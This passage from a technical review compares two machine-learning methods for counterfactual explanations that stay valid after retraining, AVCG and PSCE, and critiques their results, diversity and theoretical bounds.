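AVCG's training uses 50 masks and five codes per record. If it tries every combination, each pass through the data takes 250 classifier evaluations per record, compared with one for a generator that uses a single code and a single classifier. Training AVCG also requires switching parts of the classifier on and off, which few outsiders could do.

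The tests covered 100 inputs from each data set and were repeated five times. Retraining was simulated by training five new neural networks on the same kind of data and measuring the share of them that gave each counterfactual the desired label. The table compares AVCG with the best of three search methods that also account for uncertainty about the classifier. AVCG-R has ε = 0, the strictest setting.

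| Data set | AVCG-B: valid for new networks | AVCG-R: valid for new networks | Best search: valid for new networks | AVCG-R: diversity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Adult | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.951 | 0.017 |
| Breast cancer | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.992 | 1.078 |
| Heart disease | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.997 | 0.695 |
| Spam | 1.000 | 1.000 | 0.773 | 0.747 |
| MNIST | 0.891 | 0.482 | 0.326 | 2.442 |
| CIFAR-10 | 0.774 | 0.324 | 0.254 | 6.485 |

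All of AVCG's counterfactuals for the tabular data stayed valid after retraining, but on two of those data sets the best search method did almost as well. On images, AVCG outperformed search by a wider margin, but fewer of its counterfactuals stayed valid. AVCG-R's counterfactuals for CIFAR-10 were valid for every classifier in its own Rashomon set but for only 32% of the new networks.

The Rashomon set for the images seems to have contained just one classifier. With only one classifier, each counterfactual scores either 0 or 1, so scores that average 0.774 must have a standard deviation of 0.418. One of the rival methods has exactly these figures on CIFAR-10, and the other image scores at this setting show the same relationship between average and standard deviation. AVCG-R therefore seems to have been trained against a single classifier, the situation it was meant to avoid.

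This accident makes the benefit of using several classifiers easier to see. When ε was raised to 0.8, which admits more classifiers, AVCG-R's validity for new networks rose from 0.324 to 0.513 on CIFAR-10 and from 0.482 to 0.823 on MNIST. AVCG-B, which used the full range of masks, had higher validity than AVCG-R. But it failed for nearly a quarter of the new networks on CIFAR-10, probably because its masks were all variations of one trained network.

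The theory behind AVCG has the same gap. In one of its examples, a counterfactual has an average approval probability of 0.95 across the Rashomon set, with a variance of 0.002. Chebyshev's inequality gives a chance of at least 1 − 0.002/0.45², or 99%, that a new classifier from the set will approve it. The calculation is correct, but it assumes that the retrained classifier behaves like a random member of the set, and the image results show that it may not.

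### AVCG's speed and diversity

On the tabular data, AVCG produced a counterfactual in about 0.001 seconds. The three searches took between 0.01 and 0.04 seconds on Adult, and the slowest of them took 1.8 seconds on CIFAR-10. These times don't include training AVCG.

*AVCG* presents diversity as a second advantage because the search methods in its comparison all scored zero, each having returned only one solution. But search methods can return several. Wachter and colleagues' random restarts can produce alternatives, and so can DiCE, which the comparison leaves out.

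AVCG's objective discourages diversity. Since the generator receives x directly, it can learn the single best counterfactual for each applicant and return it for every code. The encoder can then leave the code as pure noise, which reduces the Kullback–Leibler term to zero. No other solution has a lower loss, so nothing in the objective would make a perfectly trained and sufficiently flexible AVCG vary its output. The diversity of 1.078 on the breast-cancer data must come from imperfect training or from limits in the network.

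On Adult, the collapse was almost complete, with a diversity of 0.017. Different applicants may have received nearly the same counterfactual. The average distance from a counterfactual to the real records of the desired class had a standard deviation across applicants of only 0.06, compared with 2.1 to 3.4 for the searches. Small changes to the applicant's record also had almost no effect on the result. AVCG got the best plausibility score on Adult, but a central record scores well on this measure whether or not real people resemble it.

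A generator could easily satisfy many classifiers by giving every applicant the same counterfactual, a very typical high earner, but this would be poor advice for most of them. *AVCG* reports no distances between the originals and the counterfactuals, so it is unclear how much more applicants would have to change to gain its robustness.

### A guarantee for small updates

Duell and Fan (2026), in *Provably Robust Bayesian Counterfactual Explanations under Model Changes*, take the opposite approach and optimise each counterfactual separately. Duell also led the work on AVCG. Their method, PSCE, looks for a record that meets two conditions across the plausible versions of the classifier:

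average probability of y′ ≥ 1 − δ, and variance of that probability ≤ ε

In the experiments, δ is 0.05 and ε is 0.01, so the classifiers must be at least 95% confident on average and largely agree. PSCE changes the record directly by gradient descent, and uses a variational autoencoder only to score how realistic the record is and to measure its distance from the original in latent space. A search can take 2,000 steps, and each step averages over several sampled classifiers, so PSCE needs far more classifier evaluations per applicant than a trained AVCG.

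In return, Duell and Fan prove a limit on how far the approval probability can fall when new data change the classifier:

new probability ≥ (1 − δ) − 2√(½ KL(new ‖ old))

The KL divergence here measures how far the distribution over the classifier's weights has moved. With δ = 0.05, the counterfactual keeps a probability of at least 0.5 if the divergence is at most (0.5 − 0.05)²/2, or about 0.101. A similar theorem limits the rise in variance.

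The factor of 2 in front of the square root is unnecessary because a probability always lies between 0 and 1. Removing it tightens the bound and quadruples the permitted divergence to 0.405.

Either limit is very strict for a neural network, because the divergence adds up over all the weights. Suppose a classifier has 4,000 weights and an update moves the mean of each by a tenth of its standard deviation. Each weight adds 0.005 to the divergence, for a total of 20. The lower bound on the new probability is then negative and therefore uninformative.

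Duell and Fan tested the bound on much smaller updates. They trained a classifier on 95% of the breast-cancer data, then added 1% at a time and adjusted only the last layer, at a very low learning rate. The divergence never exceeded 0.0005. The bound guaranteed a probability of at least 0.968, and the actual probability stayed above 0.997. They acknowledge that the bound is useful only when the learning rate is small.

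The guarantee also requires a counterfactual that meets the confidence condition, and PSCE does not always find one. With a Bayesian neural network as the classifier, PSCE's validity was 100% on credit data and 98% on MNIST but only 87% on the breast-cancer data. An explainer can check the condition before it returns a result, so it can report these failures.

PSCE's guarantee therefore suits a bank that makes frequent, tiny adjustments to one classifier. It is not useful if the bank trains a new classifier from scratch, and AVCG's image results show that learning from many versions of the old classifier may not be enough either. The bank can still run its earlier counterfactuals through the new classifier, using one query for each, and warn the applicants whose advice no longer holds.
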